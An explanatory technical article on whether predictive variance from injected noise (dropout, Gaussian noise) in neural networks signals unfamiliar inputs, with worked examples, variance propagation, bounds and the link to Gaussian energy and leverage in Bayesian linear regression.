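# Uncertainty from injected noise in neural networks, and whether it signals unfamiliar inputs

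## What are noise-injected networks, predictive variance and familiarity?

A noise-injected neural network adds random noise to its internal values, or multiplies them by random numbers, each time it processes an input, so the same input produces a somewhat different output on every run. Engineers introduced this noise to improve training. Many now also use it after training, running one input many times and treating the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They often also take a wide spread as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. That inference needs an argument, because the noise comes from a random number generator, which contains no information about the training data.

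### Layers and the noise in them

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, and they are the input to the next layer. In symbols, hₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁), where Wₖ is the table of weights in layer k, φ is the nonlinear function and h₀ is the input x. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum.) A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A forward pass is one run through all the layers in order. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their activations are the hidden activations h.

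A small example network has the input (1, 2) and a hidden layer of two units, with weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1). The weighted sums are 2 and 1, and ReLU leaves both unchanged, so h = (2, 1). If the output weights are 1 and 3, the output without noise is always 1·2 + 3·1 = 5.

Dropout is the best-known way of disturbing this. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed it against overfitting, the tendency of large networks to learn accidents of their training set. On each pass, dropout sets every unit to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, independently of the other units. It divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, which keeps their average where it was. With p = 0.5 the survivors double. If a pass happens to drop the second unit, h becomes (4, 0) and the output is 4. (Srivastava and colleagues write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so p and 1 − p change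 places in their formulas.)

The same paper also reports results for multiplicative Gaussian noise, which multiplies each activation by a draw from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance σ². Setting σ² = p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p = 0.5, gives the multiplier the same mean and variance as dropout's. Draws of 1.3 and 0.6 would turn h into (2.6, 0.6) and the output into 4.4. On images of handwritten digits, the network with Gaussian noise misclassified 0.95 per cent of the test images, slightly fewer than the 1.08 per cent with dropout.

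Additive Gaussian noise adds a random draw with mean zero to each activation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, draws of 0.4 and −0.2 give h = (2.4, 0.8) and an output of 4.8. Multiplicative noise differs in scale, and Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, rewrite it as additive noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the activation. Dropout and multiplicative noise therefore leave a unit at zero unchanged, while additive noise disturbs it as much as any other unit.

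Noise can be injected in other places too. *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) compared noise in the inputs, labels, activations, gradients and weights, always applying it only during training, as is usual practice. The uncertainty estimates discussed here require the noise to stay on after training.

### Predictive variance

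When the trained weights and the input x are fixed, only the noise ε changes from one forward pass to the next. The predictive variance, Var[f(x, ε)], is the average squared distance of the output f(x, ε) from its mean over that noise.

In the small network with p = 0.5 one can work it out exactly, because dropout has only four equally probable results. Both units survive (output 10), only the first does (4), only the second does (6), or neither does (0). The mean is 5, the same as without noise, and the variance is (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 13. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ such results, which rules out a full count for any network of useful size. The usual remedy is to sample. One runs the input T times, takes the mean f̄ of the outputs f₁, …, f_T, and computes

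V̂ = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (fₜ − f̄)².

Five passes with outputs 10, 4, 6, 4 and 0 have a mean of 4.8 and give V̂ = 13.2. Estimates from five passes are usually further from 13 than this. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of passes.

This calculation used no training data. The variance of 13 came from the weights, the activations and the chosen dropout rate, and raising that rate to 0.8 would quadruple it. The size of a predictive variance therefore means little by itself. If predictive variance carries information about familiarity, it must do so through its differences from one input to another.

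Srivastava and colleagues had already run repeated passes with dropout at test time, but they did so to average the outputs; about 50 passes matched the accuracy of a single pass without noise. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) used the spread of the outputs. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves dropout on at test time and treats the variance over passes as the model's uncertainty. They justify this by arguing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. The method needs no retraining and works on any network that already uses dropout, and it became common after the paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Gal and Ghahramani had in mind systems that could pass uncertain cases to a person, such as a machine that sorts letters by postcode or a system responsible for part of a nuclear power plant. They also suggested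 that a program that learns by trial and error could explore where its estimates are uncertain.

### Noise in the data and stated confidence

Two other quantities are also called uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates them with an unfamiliar coin that someone has flipped only a few times. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, and more flips would reduce it. Even someone who knew the coin was fair could not predict the next flip, and this remaining uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, is aleatoric. According to *JUCAL* (2026), aleatoric uncertainty in classification comes from wrong labels or overlapping classes, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it, though measuring an additional feature of each example might.

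Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would reduce is a useful simplification. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the distribution in use removes the uncertainty, but a single observation of another type removes it completely. *Position* (2025) raises another difficulty, which occurs when a learner has ruled out all but two models and those two flatly contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its greatest if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the range of models not yet ruled out. Predictive variance doesn't have this ambiguity, but one still has to show whether it measures epistemic uncertainty under either definition.

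Gal and Ghahramani's full formula for the predictive variance adds a term for noise in the data to the sample variance over passes. In their regression model, that term is the same for every input, so only the variance over passes can help distinguish one input from another.

A classifier's confidence is also distinct from its predictive variance. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that the output of the small network is the lead of class A over class B. The noise-free lead of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 for class A. Under dropout, the leads of 10, 4, 6 and 0 become probabilities of about 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.50, which average 0.87. The noise-free pass alone does not show that the lead can vanish under dropout. Gal and Ghahramani make the same point with a sketch of a classifier that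 assigns probability 1 to a point far from all its training data. A network can also have low confidence and no variance. If it has learned that an outcome is a fair coin flip, it may report 0.5, the lowest possible confidence, on every pass.

### Density and energy

Connecting variance with familiarity requires a measure of how usual a set of activations h is, such as a probability density p(h). The density is large where training activations are common and small where they are rare, and it integrates to one over the whole space.

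An energy is the negative logarithm of a density, plus a constant: E(h) = −log p(h) + constant. High energy therefore means low density. Exp(−E(h)) equals p(h) times a fixed factor, so it is an unnormalised density, which has the right proportions but does not integrate to one. Dividing it by its integral gives p(h). That integral is often too hard to compute, but it is not needed to compare the density at two points.

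The most important energy for networks of this kind is the Gaussian one, E(h) = ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is a covariance matrix fitted to the training activations. It records how far those activations spread from zero in each direction. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, attach one such energy to each layer of a network. For a single unit whose training activations have variance 4, the energy is h²/8, so an activation of 2 has energy 0.5 and an activation of 6 has energy 4.5. Since exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011, the fitted density is about 55 times lower at 6 than at 2. Dividing these values by the integral of exp(−E), about 5.01, gives the true densities, 0.121 and 0.0022.

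### What "familiar" can mean

An input may be familiar in the sense that it lies near a training example. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) uses this sense. Its system stores the activations of every training image and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored activations.

An input may instead be familiar because it is probable under a density fitted to the training data. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes a popular detector of this type, the Mahalanobis method. It fits a Gaussian to the last hidden activations of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class mean, scaled by that covariance. Energy measures familiarity in this second sense, and it agrees with nearness to the training examples only as far as the density fits. Suppose that half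 the training activations of a unit are at −3 and half are at +3. Their variance about zero is 9, so a Gaussian centred at zero with that variance gives the training points an energy of ½ and zero itself an energy of 0. Zero is therefore the most probable activation under the Gaussian, even though it is at a distance of 3 from every training example.

Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis uses "familiar" in a third sense, for an input that contains features the network has learned to detect. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. About ten features had an activation above 1 for images from those six classes, compared with only about six for images from the four unseen classes. They argue that the novelty detectors they studied succeed mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features. If so, an animal of a new species with the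 usual fur, eyes and legs may pass as familiar. An object may also pass as familiar if it is new in a way that the network has no feature for. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss such objects.

Experiments usually use out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as a stand-in for unfamiliar ones. These come from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. The researcher mixes OOD inputs with ordinary test inputs, scores them all, and checks whether the OOD inputs score higher. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. If two ordinary inputs score 1 and 3 and two OOD inputs score 2 and 5, the OOD input scores higher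 in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

An AUROC depends on which two groups the researcher compares. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, added noise to the activations of a language model and measured how far ten answers to the same mathematics problem disagreed. The noise raised the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones from 0.716 to 0.761, but a model can also get a familiar problem wrong. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists four threats to a classifier: the input may lie near the boundary between two classes, in a region of unreliable labels, or in a region with little training data, or it may belong to a class absent from training. Only the last two involve unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection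 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on uncertainty mistake high uncertainty for being out-of-distribution, and that methods based on features make the same mistake with distance.

### From unfamiliar input to high variance

We can now split the claim that variance signals unfamiliarity into two steps. First, an unfamiliar input produces high-energy hidden activations, and second, those activations produce high variance at the output. Whether the first step holds depends on the density model and on the features the network has learned. The second step concerns how noise passes through a network, so it may be possible to prove.

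Such a proof would bound the predictive variance, V, in terms of the energy, E. A lower bound, V ≥ cE for some positive constant c, guards against missed inputs because an input with high energy cannot have low variance. If there is also an upper bound, V ≤ CE for some positive constant C, an input with low energy cannot have high variance, which guards against false alarms. Park and Blei prove a lower bound for one family of networks.

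Each bound is weak without the other. A network with enormous variance on every input satisfies the lower bound but flags everything, and the upper bound holds even for a network with no noise, which flags nothing. With both bounds, the strength of the result depends on how far apart the constants are. If c = 1 and C = 4, and we flag every input whose variance exceeds 8, then every input with energy above 8 is flagged and no input with energy of 2 or less is. Between 2 and 8, the bounds don't determine whether an input is flagged. If most familiar and unfamiliar inputs have energies in that range, the guarantee is true but of little use. Bounds of this form also can't help with an unfamiliar input whose energy is low, such as one in the empty middle between the two clusters at −3 and +3.

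## How does injected noise become variance at the output?

In the simplest case, a single linear unit such as the output of the small example network, one can calculate the variance exactly. With noise in several layers, an exact calculation is still possible for tiny networks, but larger ones need approximations or bounds.

### One linear unit

A linear unit computes f = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ. Dropout multiplies each activation hⱼ by a random number mⱼ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of mⱼ is 1 and the mean of its square is 1/(1 − p), so its variance is 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). Since the multipliers are independent, the variances of the terms wⱼmⱼhⱼ add up:

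Var[f] = (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ wⱼ²hⱼ².

With output weights (1, 3) and activations (2, 1), the squared products of weight and activation sum to 4 + 9 = 13. At p = 0.5 the factor p/(1 − p) is 1, so the formula gives a variance of 13, the same as computing it directly from all four dropout results. For multiplicative Gaussian noise, the multiplier's variance σ² replaces p/(1 − p).

Additive noise contributes a term wⱼεⱼ for each unit, where εⱼ has variance σ², and the total is

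Var[f] = σ² Σⱼ wⱼ² = σ²‖w‖².

With σ = 0.5 this is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

The additive formula doesn't contain the activations, so additive noise immediately before a linear output gives every input the same variance, and a detector can't use that variance to tell inputs apart. Under dropout, doubling all the activations quadruples the variance. The dropout variance is a weighted sum of squared activations, as is the Gaussian energy when Σ is diagonal. But the weights in the dropout formula come from the output unit, while those in the energy come from the spread of the training activations, and nothing so far implies that the two sets of weights match.

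### Noise in two layers

When an earlier layer is noisy too, the activations h are themselves random. The law of total variance handles this by splitting the variance of f in two:

Var[f] = E[Var(f | h)] + Var(E[f | h]).

The term E[Var(f | h)] is the variance that the later noise adds for a given h, averaged over h. The term Var(E[f | h]) is the variance that the earlier noise causes in the output once the later noise is averaged out.

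We use the small network again, with input (1, 2), hidden weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), and output weights (1, 3). Dropout with p = 0.5 acts on the two inputs and then, independently, on the two hidden units. Dropout on the inputs has four equally likely outcomes. For each outcome, the linear-unit formulas give the mean and variance of the output over the hidden dropout.

| Inputs after dropout | Hidden activations | Mean output | Variance from hidden dropout |
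|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 10 | 52 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | 14 | 148 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 51. The four mean outputs have an average of 6.5 and a variance of 32.75. The predictive variance is therefore 51 + 32.75 = 83.75, compared with 13 when only the hidden units are noisy. Hidden dropout now contributes 51 instead of 13 because the input noise sometimes makes the hidden activations much larger, and their squares determine the variance.

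The noise also raises the mean output from 5 to 6.5 because of ReLU. When dropout removes the second input, the second hidden unit's weighted sum is −2, which ReLU replaces with zero. The same effect occurs in real networks. In *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) passed many copies of one image, each with different Gaussian noise, through a small trained image classifier. The output for the clean image could differ substantially from the average output for the noisy copies.

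For a deeper network, one would apply the law once per layer, starting at the input. This is difficult because each step requires the whole distribution of the previous layer's activations, and a wide layer has too many possible dropout outcomes to list.

### Small noise in many layers

If the noise is small, a linear approximation avoids this. Suppose that independent noise εₖ, with variance σ² in every unit, enters at each layer k. Let gₖ be the gradient of the output with respect to hₖ, which lists how fast the output changes as each activation in that layer changes, with all later layers responding. To first order, the noise changes the output by Σₖ gₖ·εₖ. The draws are independent, so

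Var[f] ≈ σ² Σₖ ‖gₖ‖².

In the small network with input (1, 2), the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is (1, 3), with squared length 10. A small increase in the first input raises the first hidden unit and lowers the second by the same amount as the increase, so the output changes at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2. For the second input, the rate is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore (−2, 3.5), with squared length 16.25. With noise in both layers, the predictive variance is about (10 + 16.25)σ² = 26.25σ².

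The variance is less than half as large for the input (2, 1). The weighted sums are now 2.5 and −1, and ReLU holds the second hidden unit at zero, where small changes in the inputs have no effect on it. The gradient with respect to the inputs shrinks to (1, 0.5), and the variance shrinks to about 11.25σ². So additive noise produces a variance that depends on the input, provided that a nonlinear function follows the noise. Whether that variance is related to familiarity depends on the gradients, which training can change.

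The approximation assumes that the noise never switches a ReLU unit on or off. With σ = 0.5 and input (1, 2), the second hidden sum has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it falls below zero in about 8 per cent of passes. The formula overestimates the output variance as 6.56, when the true value is about 6.04. The formula can also underestimate variance. A unit whose weighted sum is −0.5 has no gradient, so the formula gives its activation no variance. But if the noise arriving at that unit has a standard deviation of 1, it switches the unit on in 31 per cent of passes, and the activation has a variance of 0.17. A large network always has some units close to switching, and the approximation becomes poor when many of them switch. This is more likely in deep networks because noise from all the earlier layers accumulates. Smooth activation functions don't switch, but the approximation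 also becomes poor for them once the noise is large enough for the curvature of the function to matter.

If the noise enters only at the input, the formula reduces to σ² times the squared gradient with respect to the input. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, used the output variance under such noise, pooled over many images, to compare whole networks. Across image classifiers of various designs, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the error measure on test images. For a few designs, they found practically the same variance on training images as on test images, so on average it did not separate images the network had been trained on from new images of the same kind. Because these averages cover images from a single distribution, they don't show whether variance can single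 out inputs from a different one.

### Calculating the variance without sampling

One can also carry variances forward from layer to layer and skip the repeated passes. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, treat injected noise as physicists treat measurement error. They store a covariance matrix for each layer, with the variance of every activation on its diagonal and the covariance of every pair elsewhere, and update it as follows:

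- Additive noise adds its own variances to the diagonal.
- Multiplying an activation with mean μ and variance v by independent noise with mean 1 and variance s changes its variance to v + vs + μ²s.
- Weights W turn a covariance matrix A into WAWᵀ, which is exact for any distribution.
- An activation function turns A into approximately JAJᵀ, where J contains its slopes at the noise-free activations.

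In the small network with dropout at both layers and p = 0.5, dropout gives the inputs variances of 1 and 4. The hidden weights turn these into variances of 2 and 5, with a covariance of 1. Both noise-free sums are positive, so ReLU's slope is 1 at each and the calculation leaves these values unchanged. Dropout on the hidden units raises the variances to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. The output weights then give a variance of 8 + 9·11 + 2·3·1 = 113. The exact variance was 83.75, and the whole difference comes from the one case in which ReLU sets a negative sum to zero.

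Lowering the dropout rate does not fix this error. At p = 0.1, the method gives a variance of 7.91, but the exact value is 4.38, a larger relative error than at the higher rate. A lower rate drops units less often, but each dropped unit still loses its entire activation, so the noise isn't small. The error should usually be smaller in wide layers, where each weighted sum has many terms and losing one rarely changes the sum's sign.

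The method is exact when nothing nonlinear follows the noise. Postels and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units to predict a noisy sine curve on inputs between 0 and 20, with dropout (p = 0.1) only before the last layer. Their calculated standard deviation matched the one from 100 random passes, apart from sampling error, and both grew outside the training range. On standard regression datasets they put dropout on the input and the hidden layer, so some of the noise passed through a ReLU. On one of these, Boston house prices, the calculation took 0.06 seconds instead of 3.47, and the average log-likelihood of the test data fell slightly, from −2.55 to −2.65.

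The covariance matrix for N activations has N² entries, which is too many for image networks. For these networks, Postels and colleagues keep only the diagonal. They argue that this loses little because each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the image, so most pairs of units are nearly uncorrelated. Shekhovtsov and colleagues also drop the covariances, but they replace the slope of ReLU with exact averages for a Gaussian input, which accounts for units switching on or off. In the small network, leaving out the covariance lowers the result from 113 to 107.

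All these methods approximate the same variance that repeated passes estimate. If the exact variance does not track how familiar an input is, a faster approximation of it won't either.

### Upper bounds from noise size and weight norms

The variance also has a provable upper bound. The proof needs a limit on how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. An activation function φ is Lipschitz continuous with constant C if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ C|a − b| for all a and b, meaning that it multiplies the distance between two values by at most C. For ReLU, C = 1. The corresponding number for a weight matrix Wₖ is its spectral norm dₖ, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

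Zhang, Liu and Kang (2022), in *Density Regression and Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Noise Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for a network with additive Gaussian noise before and after every activation function. With biases bₖ, the network computes

vₖ = Wₖuₖ + bₖ + εₖ for k = 0, …, L, and uₖ₊₁ = φ(vₖ) + δₖ for k = 0, …, L − 1,

where u₀ is the input x and v_L is the output y. Let tₖ be the sum of the variances of εₖ over all units in the layer, and sₖ the same sum for δₖ. There is no noise on the input, so s₋₁ = 0. Let g(x) be the output of the same network without noise. Their Theorem 3 states that, if φ is Lipschitz continuous with constant C, then for fixed weights and noise variances

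Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − g(x))² ≤ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ (dₖ²sₖ₋₁ + tₖ) · (dₖ₊₁² ⋯ d_L²) · C²⁽ᴸ⁻ᵏ⁾.

For k = L, the product of later norms is empty and equals 1. The left-hand side includes both the variance and the squared shift of the mean.

One can derive the bound in a few lines. Let aₖ be the mean squared distance between vₖ with noise and vₖ without it. At the start, a₀ = t₀. In each later layer, the activation function and the weights multiply the existing squared distance by at most C²dₖ². The new noise has mean zero and is independent of everything before it, so its contribution simply adds on:

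aₖ ≤ C²dₖ²aₖ₋₁ + dₖ²sₖ₋₁ + tₖ.

Applying this repeatedly up to layer L gives the right-hand side of the theorem. The left-hand side equals a_L because a random quantity's mean squared distance from a fixed point is its variance plus the squared distance from its mean to that point.

The bound can be far from the true value. In the small network with additive noise of variance 0.25 on the two hidden units only, it gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, while the exact variance is 2.5. With n hidden units it would be n times the exact variance, because it allows for all the noise pointing in the direction to which the output is most sensitive. Depth makes the bound looser. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler version that contains the factor d²ᴸ, where d is the largest spectral norm. If d is 2 and L is 10, that factor exceeds a million.

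Even a tighter bound of this form could not connect variance with familiarity. Its right-hand side contains the noise variances, the weight norms and the constant C, but neither the input x nor any description of the training data, so it is the same for a training photograph and for random static. The weights come from training, but two networks trained on entirely different data can have the same norms and therefore the same bound. A bound in terms of energy would take the training data into account, because the energy of an activation depends on where the training activations were.

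The variance can still change from input to input, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this. They use hidden noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty that is larger for some inputs than for others, such as when measurements become noisier over part of their range. They leave the density of the inputs to future work.

Training data does enter a related calculation by Sun and Liang (2025). In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling*, they train a stochastic network with a little Gaussian noise in every hidden layer, then switch the noise off for prediction. The variance they propagate comes from uncertainty about the trained weights. They apply the law of total variance layer by layer, adding the variance due to each layer's weights to the variance carried over from the previous layer. They use the same slope approximation for the activation function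 as Postels and colleagues.

For a unit in the first hidden layer and a test input z, the variance is zᵀVar(ŵ)z, where ŵ is the unit's estimated weight vector. Sun and Liang estimate Var(ŵ) with the standard formula from linear regression, which contains the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs in the fitting data. The estimated variance is therefore high along directions in which those inputs varied little. On simulated data, their 95 per cent prediction intervals covered between 94.3 and 94.8 per cent of the test cases. These cases came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs. The injected noise in these simulations was tiny, with a variance of about 10⁻¹¹ in the first layer of the deeper network. They keep it small in the early layers because later layers can amplify it.

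### Very large noise

The size of the noise affects the differences between inputs as well as the overall scale of the variance, and with enough additive noise those differences disappear. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, prove this for the predicted class of a ReLU network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ after every activation function, when the inputs have bounded size. They show that the class scores have the form σa + b, where the vector a depends on the noise draws and the weights but not on the input. The vector b depends on the input, but none of its entries can exceed a limit B, however large σ becomes.

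The proof uses two properties of ReLU. Multiplying its argument by σ multiplies its result by σ, so the noise stays proportional to σ through every layer. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the part that depends on the input cannot grow with the noise. Suppose that in one noise draw the largest entry of a is δ larger than the next. Once σ exceeds 2B/δ, the network predicts the class with that entry for every input. As σ grows, this happens in almost every draw, so the distribution of predicted classes approaches one that is the same for all inputs.

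Ren and colleagues checked this on twenty classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As σ rose, the class distributions for different photographs became almost identical. At low noise, the response depended on the photograph. On CIFAR-10, a typical picture of a horse kept its predicted class in most passes at σ = 0.2, while an unusual one had already begun to change to "bird" or "aeroplane". They also measured the noise needed before an image kept its original class in at most half of the passes. Images that earlier research had rated as regular examples of their class needed more noise than irregular ones. The response to small noise can therefore indicate how typical an image is, at least among images from the training distribution.

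The theorem is about predicted classes, but the same decomposition also applies to predictive variance. The variance of an output of the form σa + b is σ²Var(a) plus terms that grow no faster than σ. As σ grows, the variance divided by σ² therefore approaches Var(a), which is the same for every input. In the small network with additive noise on the inputs and the hidden units, the variances for the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 26.25σ² and 11.25σ² when the noise is small, but both are about 15.9σ² when it is very large. Raising σ to make the variance easier to see may thus remove the differences between inputs that the variance was meant to show. With dropout on a single linear unit, by contrast, changing p multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor, so the ratios between inputs stay the same.

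### The error from a limited number of passes

Most users of Monte Carlo dropout estimate the variance from T random passes, and this adds an error of its own. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance V, then (T − 1)V̂/V has a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is T − 1 and its variance is 2(T − 1). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of the estimate:

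relative error ≈ √(2/(T − 1)).

The relative error of the estimated variance is 29 per cent for 25 passes and 14 per cent for 100. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 800 passes. The relative error of the standard deviation is roughly half as large, so the 100 passes that Postels and colleagues used for their sine curve give the width of the uncertainty band to within about 7 per cent.

The variance estimate can be more or less accurate when the outputs are not Gaussian. The small network's four dropout results, 10, 4, 6 and 0, have no long tails, so 25 passes give a variance estimate with a relative error of 19 per cent. If the output depends mainly on one unit that dropout removes with probability 0.1, most passes give nearly the same value and a few give a very different one, so the relative error with 25 passes is 54 per cent.

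These errors matter for detection because a detector ranks inputs by their estimated variance. If the outputs are Gaussian and an unfamiliar input has 1.5 times the true variance of a familiar one, the familiar input will still get the higher estimate about one time in six with 25 passes per input, and about one time in 50 with 100 passes. A low AUROC from a small number of passes may therefore be partly due to sampling error, which more passes or a direct calculation of the variance would reduce.

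## In which model is predictive variance exactly an energy of the input?

In Bayesian linear regression, the predictive variance is a constant plus a constant multiple of a Gaussian energy. The model has no hidden layers, so the energy is a function of the input x itself. Park and Blei start from this case and build their deep networks on it.

### The posterior and its variance

Linear regression models a number y as a function of D features x, y = wᵀx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/β. The Bayesian version also treats the weights w as uncertain. Before any data arrive, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. The N training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their measured outcomes form a vector y.

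Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the outcomes given w. The negative logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

(β/2) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² + (α/2) wᵀw = ½wᵀ(βXᵀX + αI)w − βwᵀXᵀy + constant,

where I is the identity matrix. This is quadratic in w, so the posterior, the distribution of w after seeing the data, is Gaussian. Its precision matrix is the one in the quadratic term, Λ = βXᵀX + αI. Setting the gradient to zero gives its mean, μ = βΛ⁻¹Xᵀy.

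At a test input x, the prediction wᵀx therefore has mean μᵀx and variance xᵀΛ⁻¹x. A new measurement adds its own noise, which makes the full predictive variance

Var[y | x] = 1/β + xᵀΛ⁻¹x.

The measured outcomes affect μ but do not appear in Λ, so the variance depends on where the training inputs were but not on those outcomes.

This model is also a noise-injected network, with a single linear unit that draws new weights from the posterior on every pass. The variance of its output over passes is xᵀΛ⁻¹x. The training data affect this variance through Λ, which determines how large the noise is in each direction.

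### From variance to energy

To bring out the energy, Park and Blei define

Σ = (XᵀX + (α/β)I)/N,

so that Λ = βNΣ. Substituting this into the variance gives

Var[y | x] = 1/β + (2/(βN)) E(x), with E(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

XᵀX/N contains the average product of every pair of features over the training inputs. If the features have mean zero, it is their covariance matrix. The prior adds α/(βN) to each diagonal entry, which keeps Σ invertible even if some feature never varies in training. This term shrinks as N grows. E is thus the Gaussian energy defined earlier, fitted to the training inputs instead of hidden activations.

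For the part of the variance that comes from the weights, the bounds V ≥ cE and V ≤ CE now hold with the same constant, 2/(βN), so V = 2E/(βN) and ranking inputs by variance is the same as ranking them by energy. The factor 1/N makes this variance shrink at every input as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should, while the energy settles at a fixed value. An energy of 10 is as unusual after a million examples as after a hundred, but the corresponding variance is 10,000 times smaller.

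Park and Blei turn the identity into a requirement for other models. Their density uncertainty criterion is that the variance of the prediction over the injected noise should be proportional to the energy at every input. In linear regression, a weight distribution with covariance γΣ⁻¹ meets this criterion for any positive γ. The exact posterior has γ = 1/(βN).

### Two points at the same distance

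Suppose that two features each have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. They might be people's height and arm span in standard units. Then, ignoring the small prior term,

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at distance √2 from the origin, but their energies are very different:

- E(1, 1) = ½(1 + 1 − 1.8)/0.19 ≈ 0.53
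- E(1, −1) = ½(1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 10

It is common for someone to be one standard deviation above average in both height and arm length, but very rare for someone that tall to have arms one standard deviation below average. The combination is unfamiliar even though neither measurement is odd alone, since about a third of people are at least one standard deviation from the mean in height. The difference between the two features has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a difference of 2 is nearly 4.5 standard deviations from zero. If the data are Gaussian, about one person in 130,000 has a difference at least that large, and the density at (1, −1) is about 13,000 times lower than at (1, 1).

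The regression's predictive variance is larger at (1, −1) than at (1, 1) because the two features nearly always rise and fall together in training. Its prediction is w₁ + w₂ at (1, 1) and w₁ − w₂ at (1, −1), and the data determine the sum of the weights well but their difference badly. With 100 training inputs and β = 1, weight uncertainty contributes a variance of 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.2 at (1, −1), a ratio of 19. Adding the constant measurement noise brings the full predictive variances to 1.011 and 1.2, which keeps the order but reduces the ratio to about 1.2.

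### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Statisticians used the same quantity to find unusual data points long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, describe the leverage of a training point,

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

which measures how strongly the outcome yᵢ pulls the fitted line towards itself. With no prior (α = 0), the variance of the fitted value is hᵢ/β and the leverage is 2E(xᵢ)/N. The average leverage is D/N, which corresponds to an average energy of D/2. In the example with two features, the average is therefore 1, and (1, −1) has ten times that. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point with more than twice the average leverage.

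Their example is a set of ten wooden beams, whose strength they predict from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 is not extreme in either. But the denser beams in the set tend to be drier, and beam 4 is both light and dry. It has the highest leverage of the ten, 0.604, just over twice the average of 0.3. (The model has three weights, because it includes a constant.)

The formula doesn't depend on treating the weights as random. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) keeps them fixed and asks how far off the prediction for point i will be if one fits the model without that point. The variance of this error, over the noise in the measurements, is

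1/β + (1/β) xᵢᵀ(X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ)⁻¹xᵢ = (1/β)/(1 − hᵢ),

where X₋ᵢ is X without row i. The left-hand side is the Bayesian predictive variance with α = 0. For beam 4 it is about 2.5 times the noise variance. For beam 6, which lies near the middle of the data and has a leverage of 0.148, it is about 1.2 times. High energy thus implies larger expected errors as well as a wider posterior, provided that the linear model is correct.

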